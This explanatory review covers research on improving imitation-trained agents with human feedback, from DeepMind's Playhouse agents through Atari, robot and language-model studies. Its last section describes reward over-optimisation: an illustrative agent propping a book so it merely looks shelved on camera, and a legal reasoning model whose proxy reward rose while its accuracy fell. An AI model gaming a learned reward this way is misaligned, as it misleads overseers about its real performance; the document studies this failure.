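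### Removing an unwanted way of doing a task

Sometimes the agent has copied two ways of completing a task, and only one is acceptable. *Behavior Uncloning* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that learned to hand over a knife sometimes handle first and sometimes blade first. Both ways would get the same success label, because both complete the handover.

The method needs recordings labelled by which way the robot did the task. A classifier learns to identify which way is being used from the policy's internal features or predicted actions. Training then adjusts the policy until the classifier classifies its behaviour as acceptable, while a cloning loss on acceptable examples preserves the skill. The adjustment applies only to moments when the robot could still do the task either way, since changing course after it has presented the blade would mostly spoil the movement.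 The adjustment takes fewer than 500 training steps, and the classifier is not needed afterwards.

Averaged over the four simulated tasks, the results were:

| Policy | Completed acceptably | Completed in any way |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 90% |
| Contrastive preference learning | 65% | 71% |
| Behavior uncloning | 84% | 86% |
| Retrained on acceptable recordings only | 88% | 88% |

CPL shifted the robots towards the acceptable ways of doing the task but made them less able to finish it. Tests on a four-legged robot's route show why training includes the cloning loss. Without it, the robot finished 53% of the time and did so acceptably 27% of the time. With the cloning loss alone, it always finished but took the acceptable route 49% of the time. With the cloning loss and the rest of the training objective together, it finished 85% of the time and did so acceptably 84% of the time.

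Retraining on acceptable recordings did slightly better overall, so someone who still has the original data and clean labels may not need a more complex method. Wang and colleagues also edited a policy using only labelled recordings of its own attempts, which raised acceptable completions on one task from 48% to 88%. In every case, a person or a rule had to identify the different ways of doing the task in advance. That is easier for handling a knife than for the many small habits an agent copies from people in a house.

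## What feedback added in the Playhouse experiments

The DeepMind team tested the BC+RL agent in three ways. People played with it live, raters judged how it continued recorded scenarios, and programs checked whether it had completed simple set tasks. It beat the BC agent in all three tests. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from people's judgements, because the BC+RL agent had also practised in the simulator and the BC agent had not.

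### Live sessions

In the live test, a person played the setter for five minutes, made 3.5 requests on average, and reported after each interaction whether it had succeeded. People also played the solver under similar conditions to provide a human baseline.

The BC+RL agent succeeded 89% of the time. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives this as 93% of the human success rate in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people succeeded about 96% or 97% of the time. The agent therefore failed roughly three times as often as people did.

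The imitation agent in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* had succeeded a little over 70% of the time in similar sessions a year earlier, so the failure rate fell from nearly 30% to 11%. This comparison is only a rough guide to what feedback added, because the 2022 BC agent was larger (71 million parameters instead of about 57 million) and used a revised network.

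Chance probably doesn't distort the 89% figure much. The team usually ran about 2,200 live episodes per agent, and even with one judgement per episode, the standard error would be under one percentage point. Setters also tended to make easier requests of weaker agents, which is a bigger problem because it would have helped the BC agent. The live sessions may therefore understate the difference between the two agents.

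### Frozen scenarios

The *Standardised Test Suite*, the faster evaluation method described earlier, tests every agent on the same recorded episodes, called scenarios. The software replays each episode to a point partway through, such as just after a setter has asked the solver to touch a candle with a pillow. During the replay, the agent receives what the original solver saw, and the software makes it take the same actions, so its memory matches the recording. The agent then acts freely for a fixed time, and raters judge whether it succeeds.

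After the takeover, the setter stands still and says nothing, because the recorded reactions would no longer fit the solver's actions. The suite therefore can't test a real conversation or a task that requires the solver to hand something to the setter.

The first version had 160 scenarios. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* reports that this version's ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.81 with the ranking from live sessions, compared with 0.64 for the programmed tests and 0.46 for the probability that agents gave to people's recorded actions.

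For the feedback experiment, the team used the 162 harder scenarios, in which people had tried to find requests that the agent would struggle with. One setter asked for a triangle made of books, and another wanted an object used for drying placed next to something to sit on. A third told the agent to eat two fruits, which it has no action for, so a perfect score may be impossible. Each agent made 1,620 attempts, ten per scenario.

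Raters judged the BC+RL agent successful significantly more often than the BC agent. The choice of scenarios may have contributed to this, because they came from recordings of people playing with imitation agents, and those people were probably looking for such agents' weaknesses. The BC+RL agent also did better in the live sessions, which didn't have this bias.

Rater errors are unlikely to explain the result, since random errors make agents look more alike. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, put people's balanced accuracy on such episodes at about 88%, because raters disagree. If raters mistake successes for failures as often as the reverse, a true gap of 10 percentage points between two agents would appear as 7.6 points.

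The same study shows why people had to do the judging. A network built to detect success in the Playhouse learned from 546,887 recorded episodes. Its balanced accuracy was 85.4% when new agents attempted familiar tasks, but 49.9% on unfamiliar tasks, which is no better than guessing. Three of Du and colleagues' examples of unfamiliar tasks, including pushing a train engine with a toy bird, are also among the 162 scenarios.

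### More training, a larger network or a programmed reward

The team also compared feedback with other ways to improve the agent, including more imitation training. In the "Position" task, the agent is told to put one named object next to another, and a program checks whether it did so. Cloning stopped improving the BC agent's performance on this task after about 700,000 updates, but adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate, even though the agent never received a reward from the task's program.

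More training on the same recordings therefore can't explain the gain, though additional recordings might have helped. In 2021, the team increased the training data in steps from a sixteenth of the dataset to all of it, and people judged the agents successful more often as the data grew. The team concluded that they might still have too little data.

The BC+RL agent, with 71 million parameters, beat a BC agent with 165 million on both the programmed tests and the 162 scenarios, so adding feedback worked better than enlarging the network. The smaller agent was also more practical, because the team had earlier found an imitation agent of the larger size too slow to play live with people.

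The BC+RL agent outperformed the BC agent at all four sizes the team tried, from 5 million to 165 million parameters, and it improved with each increase in size. But the reward model grew along with the agent, so the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the larger agent or the larger reward model.

The most informative comparison was with an agent trained by reinforcement learning on programmed rewards for six tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, placing one object beside another, naming a colour, counting, and saying whether something exists. It did well on those tasks but poorly on the 162 scenarios. The BC+RL agent improved on all six tasks without training on any of them.

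The team attributes this to the agent with programmed rewards being unable to handle the variety of people's requests. Programmed checks are also crude. If someone asks what colour an object is, "blue", "light blue" and "cyan" may all be good answers, and a programmer has to anticipate each of them. In 2021, the team found that correcting the counting test afterwards could change an agent's score by up to 30%. A reward with such flaws would train an agent to pass the programmed check rather than give the person what they asked for.

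However, the agent with programmed rewards practised on six kinds of templated instruction, while the BC+RL agent practised on thousands of different requests from people. Some of the BC+RL agent's advantage may come from the variety of the requests rather than the source of the reward.

### Why movement improved more than speech

Feedback helped the agent much more with movement than with answering questions. The team did not establish why, but their set-up suggests possible reasons.

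The reinforcement learning loss had half the weight of the cloning loss for movement, but only a fiftieth for language. Relative to imitation, the learned reward therefore had far less influence on what the agent said than on how it moved. Replayed setters also couldn't respond to the agent's words, which limited what it could learn about conversation.

There may also have been less room for improvement in question answering. On the first version of the test suite, an agent without vision answered questions reasonably well, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. If guessing already earns an agent part of the score, better behaviour has less effect on the total.

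The BC+RL agent also finished tasks sooner than the BC agent, especially those that involved movement. The team measured the time from a request until a person judged it complete, then plotted the share of successes reached within each length of time. These curves also rise when an agent succeeds more often, so they don't measure speed alone.

Raters marked wrong turns but were not asked to mark slowness, so some of the agent's extra speed may have come from the discount on later rewards rather than from the raters' judgement.

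### Building towers in two rounds

As an agent improves, it starts doing things that nobody has judged, and the reward model becomes less reliable. The team therefore tested whether they could repeat the process with new judgements.

The team chose a single task, building a tower. Setters received a prompt to ask for a tower and decided on the details themselves, such as which objects to use or where to put it. The team first collected 55,000 episodes with the BC agent, had raters mark them, trained a reward model on the marks and used it to train a BC+RL agent. They then collected another 66,000 episodes with this improved agent and had those marked too. A reward model trained on both sets provided the reward for a second BC+RL agent. In each round, the team started both the reward model and the new agent from the BC agent's parameters.

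The team tested all the agents on a separate set of frozen tower scenarios. DeepMind published these success rates:

| Solver | Episodes marked for tower building | Success |
|---|---|---|
| BC agent | None | 28% |
| BC+RL agent, first round | 55,000 | 57% |
| BC+RL agent, second round | 121,000 | 72% |
| People | None | 61% |

The second round improved the success rate by 15 percentage points, but it also more than doubled the amount of feedback. To tell whether it mattered that the new episodes came from the improved agent, the team would have had to collect another 66,000 episodes with the original BC agent and compare the results, which they did not report doing.

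Teaching one skill this way also took a lot of time. If the episodes lasted the usual five minutes, they add up to about 10,000 hours of play, more than a third of the total in the 2021 imitation dataset, which covered every kind of request. Raters spent additional time marking the episodes.

The second agent beat the average participant, but this doesn't show that it would beat a skilled person who was trying hard. On the first version of the test suite, the average person succeeded about 73% of the time, while experts came close to 100%. The team reviewed 100 human failures on that suite. In 25 of them the participant didn't attempt the task, in 13 they ran out of time, and in 19 they were too imprecise, such as when they failed to balance one object on another.

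If a quarter of the human failures at tower building were also cases where the person didn't try, and those people would otherwise have succeeded, the human success rate would be about 71%, almost the same as the agent's. The real proportion is unknown, and balance probably causes more failures in tower building than in most tasks.

Google DeepMind found a similar problem with human baselines in its later work on games. *SIMA 2* reports that experienced players often failed because they were not paying attention at the start, the system lagged, or the controls were awkward. Some tasks had time limits as short as three seconds, so the team also reported how well people did without the limits.

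Even so, the second agent's 72% on the tower task is the clearest sign in these experiments that feedback can take an agent beyond the people it imitates. An agent that perfectly copied people like those in the test, including their mistakes, would succeed about 61% of the time. A majority effect like the one in the chess experiments could in principle remove some lapses too, but it would have to make up for the BC agent's much lower success rate of 28%.

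The paper mentions preliminary experiments on answering questions by naming objects but gives no results, so it is unclear whether repeated rounds of feedback would help as much with speech.

### What else could explain the gains

Four of the agents in the paper differ in how they practised and where their reward came from:

| Agent | Requests during practice | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| BC | No practice | None |
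| BC+RL | Recorded human requests | Utility learned from marks |
| BC+RL, autoregressive reward | Recorded human requests | Predicted marks |
| BC+RL, programmed reward | Six templated tasks | Programmed checks |

The BC+RL agent had both practice and human evaluations, which the BC agent lacked. Practice may help even without evaluations. In 2020, adversarial imitation and setter replay together raised the solver's success rate from 37% to 57%, though the agent was rewarded only for resembling people. The 2022 paper includes no agent trained this way, so its comparison doesn't show how much evaluations add on top of practice.

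The agent trained with the autoregressive reward model also practised but did less well, so practice alone can't account for the whole result.

The paper doesn't compare collecting feedback with spending the same human time on more demonstrations, so it doesn't show which was the better use of that time. Collecting the feedback took a great deal of work. Raters marked about three and a half years of play, whereas the 2021 agent learned from about 2.6 years of demonstrations. Some of the marked episodes showed people playing with people and may have come from the existing recordings, so the amount of new play is uncertain.

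There are reasons to think more demonstrations would have helped. The 2021 agent was still improving with more data, and it needed only about an hour of demonstrations to learn to clear a surface. The BC agent was far below human performance at building towers, so it could have improved a lot before copied mistakes became the main obstacle. The hour for clearing can't be compared fairly with the 10,000 hours for towers, because the tasks differ in difficulty and the team measured success differently. Still, the gap shows why it would be useful to run an experiment that gave demonstrations and feedback the same amount of human time.

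The team could also have cloned only the segments that raters judged good, but the paper reports no such test. This comparison would have used the same human judgements without reinforcement learning, and would have shown whether the agent needed practice or only better examples.

The paper also did not test cloning the co-pilots' corrections, which were demonstrations in the situations where the agent was weakest. The BC+RL agent's cloning loss used only recordings of people playing with people. Adding the corrections might have produced some of the same gains with less effort.

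All these results come from one team and one simulated house. They would be hard for other researchers to repeat, because the team did not release the environment, data or annotation tools, and the project as a whole collected more than 25 years of interactions. No independent replication appears to exist. *SIMA 2* later trained an agent in the Playhouse, but its reinforcement learning did not use raters' marks, so it does not replicate these results.

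## What feedback added in other games, robots and language models

Researchers have also used judgements to train other imitation systems in games, on robots and with text. Some of these studies separate the effects of judgements, corrections and practice better than the Playhouse work did. In others, a program made the judgements instead of a person, so they test the training method but not the human judges.

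### Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined imitation with judgements four years before DeepMind's Playhouse work. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent learned to imitate the tester through a loss that pushes the estimated value of the tester's action above the values of the other actions. It then played for 50 million steps, or about 39 days of game time, while a reward model learned from comparisons between pairs of 1.7-second clips of the agent's play. The researchers blacked out the on-screen score so that the agent couldn't use it.

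In most runs, a program made the comparisons by checking which clip earned more points. A full run used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours at the paper's rate of 750 an hour.

According to the paper's results section, agents trained on demonstrations and comparisons beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye. The abstract reports wins in only seven of nine games, which the discussion links to runs with only about 1,000 comparisons. In Private Eye, the comparisons made the agent much worse. Points are so rare there that most pairs of clips contain none, and comparing two such clips gives the reward model almost nothing to learn from.

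The researchers partly fixed the problem without further labelling by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips of the tester's play and assuming that the tester's were better. This helped in Private Eye and in two other games where points are hard to find, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

The table shows average scores for the tester, for an agent trained with all these comparisons, and for an agent that had the same demonstrations but learned from the game's real score.

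| Game | Tester | Learned reward | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman play only in Pong and Enduro. The agent's average in Breakout was also above the tester's, but results there varied a lot between runs. The tester was weak at all three games, and lost at Pong by eight points on average. In the other six games the agent stayed well below the tester. In five of those six, an agent trained on the real score also stayed below the tester, so the learned reward isn't the only reason for the shortfall.

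Comparisons also don't record how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 11 points and a clip worth 100 both beat a clip worth 10, and both comparisons produce the same label. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that can shoot enemies or collect divers and bring them to the surface. The agent never learned to surface, partly because the comparisons didn't show how much more the divers were worth.

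In some runs, contractors made the comparisons instead of the program. Their comparisons worked about as well as the program's in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Enduro, the trained agents beat human play in every condition. This is the best evidence here that agents can surpass the demonstrator, but the demonstrations hurt performance, since an agent that learned from comparisons alone scored higher, at about 1,600.

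The experiment also tests the DeepMind team's theoretical argument for imitating first. Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, no matter how many comparisons they received. The demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge lasted about 20 minutes in total. Across the games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

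How long an agent should keep imitating seems to depend on who it imitates. When the researchers gradually removed the imitation loss during practice, the agent improved in Enduro but got worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

As in the Playhouse, the imitation baseline had no practice, while the other agents practised for 50 million steps. The gain over imitation therefore combines the effects of practice and judgement. The failures without demonstrations show only that practice and comparisons aren't always enough by themselves.

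In *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025) derived upper limits on how much an agent loses while it learns from preferences. These limits shrink as the number of demonstrations grows. In simulated control tasks, their method, which combines cloning with preference learning, lost less than either did alone.

### Choosing one route in a console game

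An agent that imitates many people learns all of their habits, but a game designer may want only one of those habits. Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, studied this problem in *Bleeding Edge*, an Xbox game for two teams of four. Each match starts on a small island, where players run for about ten seconds to one of three jumppads that launch them onto the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same jumppad.

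A policy with 103 million parameters, cloned from 9,875 hours of recorded play, reached a jumppad in 56% of 1,000 attempts, while an agent acting at random never did. The low figure probably reflects distribution shift, since the recordings covered 13 characters but the tests used only one, and the agent started each test without the preceding few seconds of play it would have had in training.

The researchers then trained the policy further on 300 successful recordings of the test character, 100 for each jumppad. This raised the success rate to 89%, with attempts spread fairly evenly over the three jumppads. Choosing the successful recordings required judging people's behaviour, but nobody had yet judged the agent's.

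A policy trained on the 300 recordings alone failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the one that had first copied general play. It also seemed worse at recovering after drifting from the recorded routes.

A program supplied the judgements by ranking the agent's attempts. It put attempts that reached the chosen jumppad first, those that reached any other jumppad second and failures last, with faster attempts ahead of slower ones. A reward model trained on about 100 of the resulting comparisons correctly predicted over 90% of new ones. The paper estimates that a person could have made those 100 or so comparisons in less than an hour.

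After a further 9,600 practice attempts, about a day of play, the agent consistently took the left jumppad. Training it to take the right one stalled at about 40%. The right jumppad was harder for this agent, although the two tasks look equally hard. Players start on both sides of the island, but only 1% of the agent's successful runs to the right jumppad had started on the right-hand side. When it started there, it almost never took the jumppad that would have earned the reward.

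The extra imitation seems to have caused this. The policy cloned from general play learned to go left or right about equally well, though its final success rate was lower. Training on 300 good recordings had made the agent more reliable but its behaviour less varied, so the judgements had less to select from. Wagenmaker and colleagues later addressed this problem by adding variety to cloned robot policies.

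Jelley and colleagues solved this problem by using the judgements twice. They first trained the agent to clone the 20% of its own attempts that the reward model scored highest, then used the reward model for reinforcement learning. With the added cloning step, the agent learned to reach the right jumppad reliably within the same training budget, and it learned to reach the left one faster. The Playhouse team reported no test of cloning only well-judged behaviour.

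The study provides little evidence about human feedback, because a program made the judgements and there is an exact answer to which jumppad the agent reached. A designer who wanted only the left jumppad could also have trained the agent to imitate the 100 curated recordings that end there. The agent could not surpass its demonstrators in any interesting sense, because the aim was to make it behave like some of them.

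Open-ended tasks are a harder test. The BASALT competitions set tasks in Minecraft that have no well-defined reward, and people compare videos of the entrants. *BEDD* (2023), which published 14,000 videos of human play and more than 3,000 of these comparisons, reported that no agent had matched people after two years of competition.

### Robots that practise laundry, coffee and boxes

Practice is harder to run on real robots because someone has to reset the scene after each attempt, and a failed attempt can break things. The robots in the studies below use *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, large networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and produce movements.

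Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, first trained such a model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots. The company then improved it through practice at folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π*0.6*). People labelled each attempt a success or a failure. In some sessions an expert also watched the robot and took over to correct it.

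The robot lost one point for every time step and a large number of points for a failure, while a success ended the attempt with no further penalty. The researchers trained a second network to predict the remaining penalty from the camera images. They used its predictions to work out which actions had gone better than expected, and trained an advantage-conditioned policy on the result.

The comparison model was the same pretrained model fine-tuned on demonstrations of each task. Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for espresso and varied laundry, and roughly halved the failures. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry, where the test item was a button-up shirt.

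The extra speed came from a penalty for each time step, which favoured a fast success over a slow one. The raters judged only whether an attempt succeeded, which included finishing within a time limit. The discount on later rewards may have made the Playhouse agent faster in a similar way.

Corrections are easier to separate out, because two of the experiments didn't use them:

| Task | Attempts in each of two rounds | Corrections | Result |
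|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 | No | 50% more completions per hour |
| One T-shirt, collar facing up | 600 | No | 97% success |
| Cardboard boxes | 600, plus 360 with an expert | Yes | Twice as many completions per hour |

So success labels and practice can improve a robot without any corrections. For T-shirts and shorts, the first round raised success above 90%, and the second mainly made the robot faster. With the boxes, completions per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. The box experiment can't show how much the corrections contributed, because the robot also learned from 600 attempts of its own in each round.

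Amin and colleagues used corrections mostly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't have found alone. They don't regard corrections as ideal examples, because taking over from the robot disrupts the task, even experts correct unevenly, and a correction rarely teaches a robot to work faster.

The collar test comes closest to removing an unwanted habit. The robot started from a position where, after training on demonstrations, it often folded the shirt wrongly. A looser standard might have accepted a shirt folded with the collar underneath, but people counted it as a failure, and 1,200 attempts were enough to make the mistake rare. Imitating mixed recordings would not have supplied that judgement about how to do the task.

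The experiments do not include practice without labels, so they can't fully separate the effect of the labels from that of the practice. They show, however, that labelled practice is not enough without a suitable training method. The researchers trained on the same T-shirt data with weighted cloning and with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither improved much on the model fine-tuned on demonstrations, and weighted cloning produced a noticeably slower robot.

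### A robot experiment in which practice added nothing

In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) tried a similar method on a cheap robot arm that moves a chess king from one named square to another. They used an earlier Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, and ran the practice experiments in simulation, where they could test every policy on 1,000 attempts. A scripted program that made human-like errors supplied the demonstrations.

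In one experiment, a policy cloned from 1,000 demonstrations made 1,000 attempts, and a new policy was trained on both sets. Another experiment used 10,000 of each. The cloned policies succeeded 32% and 60% of the time, respectively, so the attempts included plenty of successes and failures to learn from.

They tried cloning only the successful attempts, labelling every action by whether its attempt succeeded, and labelling actions with a learned value network, as Physical Intelligence had done. None of these improved on cloning the demonstrations by more than the noise in the tests, about three percentage points either way. One policy had clearly learned to use the labels, since it succeeded 30% of the time when given the label for good actions and 24% when given the label for bad ones. But even with the good label, it did no better than plain cloning.

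Corrections didn't help consistently either. In these runs, software detected an approaching failure and handed control to the scripted program, which fixed the problem and then returned control.

This does not amount to a failed replication, because the simulator graded the attempts, each setting had only one training run, and Kripner and Straka left out two parts of the original method: pretraining with advantage labels and corrections by people. The missing human corrections can't fully explain the result, because Physical Intelligence's robots improved at folding shirts without any. The missing pretraining might, or further imitation might still have improved performance on this task, since with 10,000 demonstrations, longer training alone was still raising the success rate, from 60% to 64%.

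More demonstrations also seemed to help on the real arm. A policy that started from π0.5 and cloned 128 human demonstrations succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts. One that cloned the simulated demonstrations first and then the same 128 succeeded in 18.

The study also found that omitting one training step can make imitation look less effective than it is. Researchers often reduce the *learning rate*, the size of each adjustment to the network, to zero near the end of training. With 10,000 demonstrations, one policy succeeded 29% of the time before this step and 60% after it. An experimenter who compared a feedback-trained policy with an imitation policy that had skipped the step could wrongly attribute this 31-percentage-point difference to the feedback.

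Validation loss did not reveal such problems. With 100 demonstrations, it was lowest when the policy never succeeded, and it more than doubled while the success rate rose to 10%. DeepMind's team had found the same kind of mismatch in the Playhouse.

### Takeovers as a source of judgements

Most recent robot projects use labels, corrections and practice together, because the same sessions produce all three. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared their experience of eight tasks, including restocking groceries and jobs lasting three to five minutes. A single policy trained on the robots' attempts and on human interventions succeeded 95% of the time on average.

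The largest gains came on the long tasks, where a cloned policy has the most time to drift from the recordings it was trained on. But the policy learned from rewards, interventions and practice together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

*ROVE* (2026) uses even more sources for a humanoid robot with dexterous hands, estimating the value of each situation from the robot's attempts, human interventions and videos of people. The paper reports improvement on two real tasks over several rounds.

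*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) turns each takeover into preference pairs. While the operator has control, the policy keeps predicting what it would do, but the robot doesn't act on these predictions. Each prediction becomes the rejected half of a pair, and what the robot actually did next becomes the preferred half. The operator can see the latest prediction on a display. If they hand back control after looking at it, the method treats that prediction as acceptable instead of rejecting it.

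The operator's correction provides two different actions for the same situation, which direct preference optimisation needs and the Playhouse marks could not provide. It also shows the policy what to do instead, so any improvement could come from copying the operator as well as from the judgement that the policy was about to go wrong. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) also fine-tunes robot policies on preferences gathered with human help, but tests only VLA models that generate actions piece by piece, as language models generate text.

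In Chen and colleagues' humanoid experiments, described earlier, the expert only compared attempts and never showed the robot what to do, so the feedback contained evaluation but no correction.

### Language models

Jelley and colleagues modelled their procedure on how developers train language models. Developers first train a model to predict text from the internet, then usually train it to imitate answers written by people, and finally train it on judgements of its own answers.

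Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), at OpenAI, tested this on summaries in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. Their demonstrations were Reddit posts with short summaries written by the posters. The researchers trained a model to imitate these summaries, collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries, trained a reward model on the comparisons, and then applied reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

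Raters preferred summaries from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times larger, trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. For a feedback-trained model larger than the first, it was about 70%, but this partly reflected a preference for longer summaries, and adjusting for length reduced it to about 65%.

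Here a system trained on judgements clearly surpassed the people it had first copied, at least according to the raters. But those people were Reddit users, not professional writers, and they weren't writing for these raters. A model can beat such demonstrators by learning what the raters want from a summary, without understanding the posts any better.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to many more. In the best-known result, people preferred answers from a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But GPT-3 had not been trained on the contractors' example answers, so this comparison mixes the effect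 of those answers with the effect of the rankings.

The relevant baseline is a model trained only to imitate the contractors' answers. Raters preferred this baseline to GPT-3, and preferred the feedback-trained model to the baseline. The main results don't compare the feedback-trained model with the contractors themselves. During reinforcement learning, the researchers kept training the model to predict ordinary text, which limited the decline in its other skills, much as the cloning loss did in the Playhouse.

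*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct comparison with demonstrators. People answered questions by searching the web through a simple text browser and quoting what they found. OpenAI's researchers trained a model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations, and trained a reward model on about 21,500 comparisons between answers.

Their best system wrote 64 answers with the cloned policy and chose the one that the reward model scored highest, without using reinforcement learning. People preferred its answers to the cloned policy's 68% of the time, and to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. The comparison with the demonstrators is fairer than the one with the Reddit users, because the demonstrators had used the same browser and answered the same kind of question. With reinforcement learning but no selection step, people preferred the system's answers to the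 cloned policy's only 58% of the time.

Writing 64 answers gives the model practice that a person doesn't get. But the extra answers can't explain the gain by themselves, because they are useless without a way to choose among them. The same sampling would be much harder for a robot, because it can't fold a shirt 64 times and keep the best attempt.

More recent systems learn from their users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict which chatbot replies users would give a heart. Training a chatbot on these predictions increased the number of hearts by 28% in a live test. The same year, the makers of the code editor Cursor reported training its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

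These judgements cost almost nothing to collect, and they come from the people the system is meant to serve. Both results compare a new version of a product with an existing one, so neither shows how much feedback improves on imitation. Both also measure success by the signal that training rewarded, so a rise in hearts shows that the training worked, but not whether the replies were more useful.

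### The results side by side

The domains use different measures, so the sizes of the gains aren't comparable from row to row.

| Domain | Kind of judgement | Gain over imitation | Better than the demonstrators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine Atari games | Comparisons of clips, mostly by a program | Better in seven or eight games, worse in Private Eye | Yes in Pong and Enduro |
| Console game | Rankings by a program | From all three jumppads about equally to one chosen jumppad | Not the aim |
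| Laundry, espresso and boxes | Human success labels, with corrections on some tasks | 50% to over 100% more completions per hour | Not established |
| Chess king, simulated arm | Success labels from the simulator | None measurable | No |
| Fleet of 16 robots | Sparse rewards, with human interventions | Largest on long tasks; 95% average success after training | Not established |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Human comparisons | Preferred to the users' summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a larger imitator | Yes |
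| General requests to a language model | Human rankings | Raters preferred the feedback-trained model | Not established |
| Answers from web searches | Human comparisons | Preferred to the imitator's answers 68% of the time | Yes, preferred 56% of the time |

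## Where human judgement misleads the agent

Training on judgements makes approved behaviour more common, even when the approval was a mistake. Sometimes the raters are right, but the reward model predicts their judgements badly. At other times it predicts their judgements well, but the raters approved of the wrong thing or had no time to check.

### Behaviour the reward model has not seen

In 2020, DeepMind's team trained a network to estimate the probability that raters would call an episode a success, given the solver's view and the setter's instruction. The team trained it only on recordings of people following instructions, then tried it on agents. Raters had labelled 93.27% of these recordings successful.

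*Imitating Interactive Intelligence* reports that the network's balanced accuracy was 82.17% on people's episodes and 62.47% on the best agent's. Additional human raters averaged 90.24% across episodes of people and of simplified versions of the agent. Since guessing scores 50%, the network's advantage over guessing was only about 40% as large on the best agent's episodes as on people's. Even that figure may be too high, because the team chose between candidate networks partly by their accuracy on episodes from two trained agents.

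Across many versions of the agent, the same network's predicted success rates closely followed the raters' (R² = 0.923). False successes and false failures can cancel out in an average, so a network can rank agents well while mislabelling many of their episodes. These errors do more harm in reinforcement learning, because if the network regularly labels one kind of failure as success, training makes that failure more common.

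In *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the reward predicted by the learned reward model rose steadily during training and was about as high on held-out episodes as on training episodes. The agent had therefore not just memorised particular requests. But the same reward model scored both sets, so only the later tests with people could show that the agent's behaviour had improved.

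### When the learned reward rises and quality falls

*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when an agent's learned reward keeps rising while its behaviour gets worse. Suppose an agent lays a book on the shelf in 49% of attempts and drops it there in another 49%. In the other 2%, it props the book against the front of the shelf, where it looks shelved on camera. A careful judge would score these three outcomes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, respectively.

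The reward model gives 60% of its weight to true quality and 40% to a flaw, which is worth 1 for the propped book and 0 otherwise. Its rewards are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. (The numbers adapt an example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), with the flaw's values chosen for illustration.) On 98% of the agent's behaviour, this reward model ranks attempts correctly. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policies are:

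| β | Lays down | Drops | Props | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, the agent mostly learns to lay the book down instead of dropping it, which raises both the learned reward and the quality. Once it hardly ever drops the book, it can increase the learned reward further only by propping the book up.

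Leo Gao and colleagues measured this pattern in language models in 2022. They optimised against learned reward models of different sizes, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO, and scored the results with a separate reference model. The gap between the learned and reference models' scores grew predictably as optimisation became stronger. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that this gap measures how far the policy has exploited the learned model's quirks. However, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a synthetic reward model, rather than people, provided the measure of true quality.

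*Better Call Reward* (2026) instead measured whether a legal reasoning model's answers were correct. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while its accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. On 320 held-out examples, training turned 141 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 4. The answers also grew by 86 words on average and included more citations and legal jargon.

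At step 45, the KL divergence from the starting policy was only about 0.007, so staying close to that policy by this measure did not protect accuracy. The study is about optimising a flawed score and doesn't show that human raters would have made the same errors.

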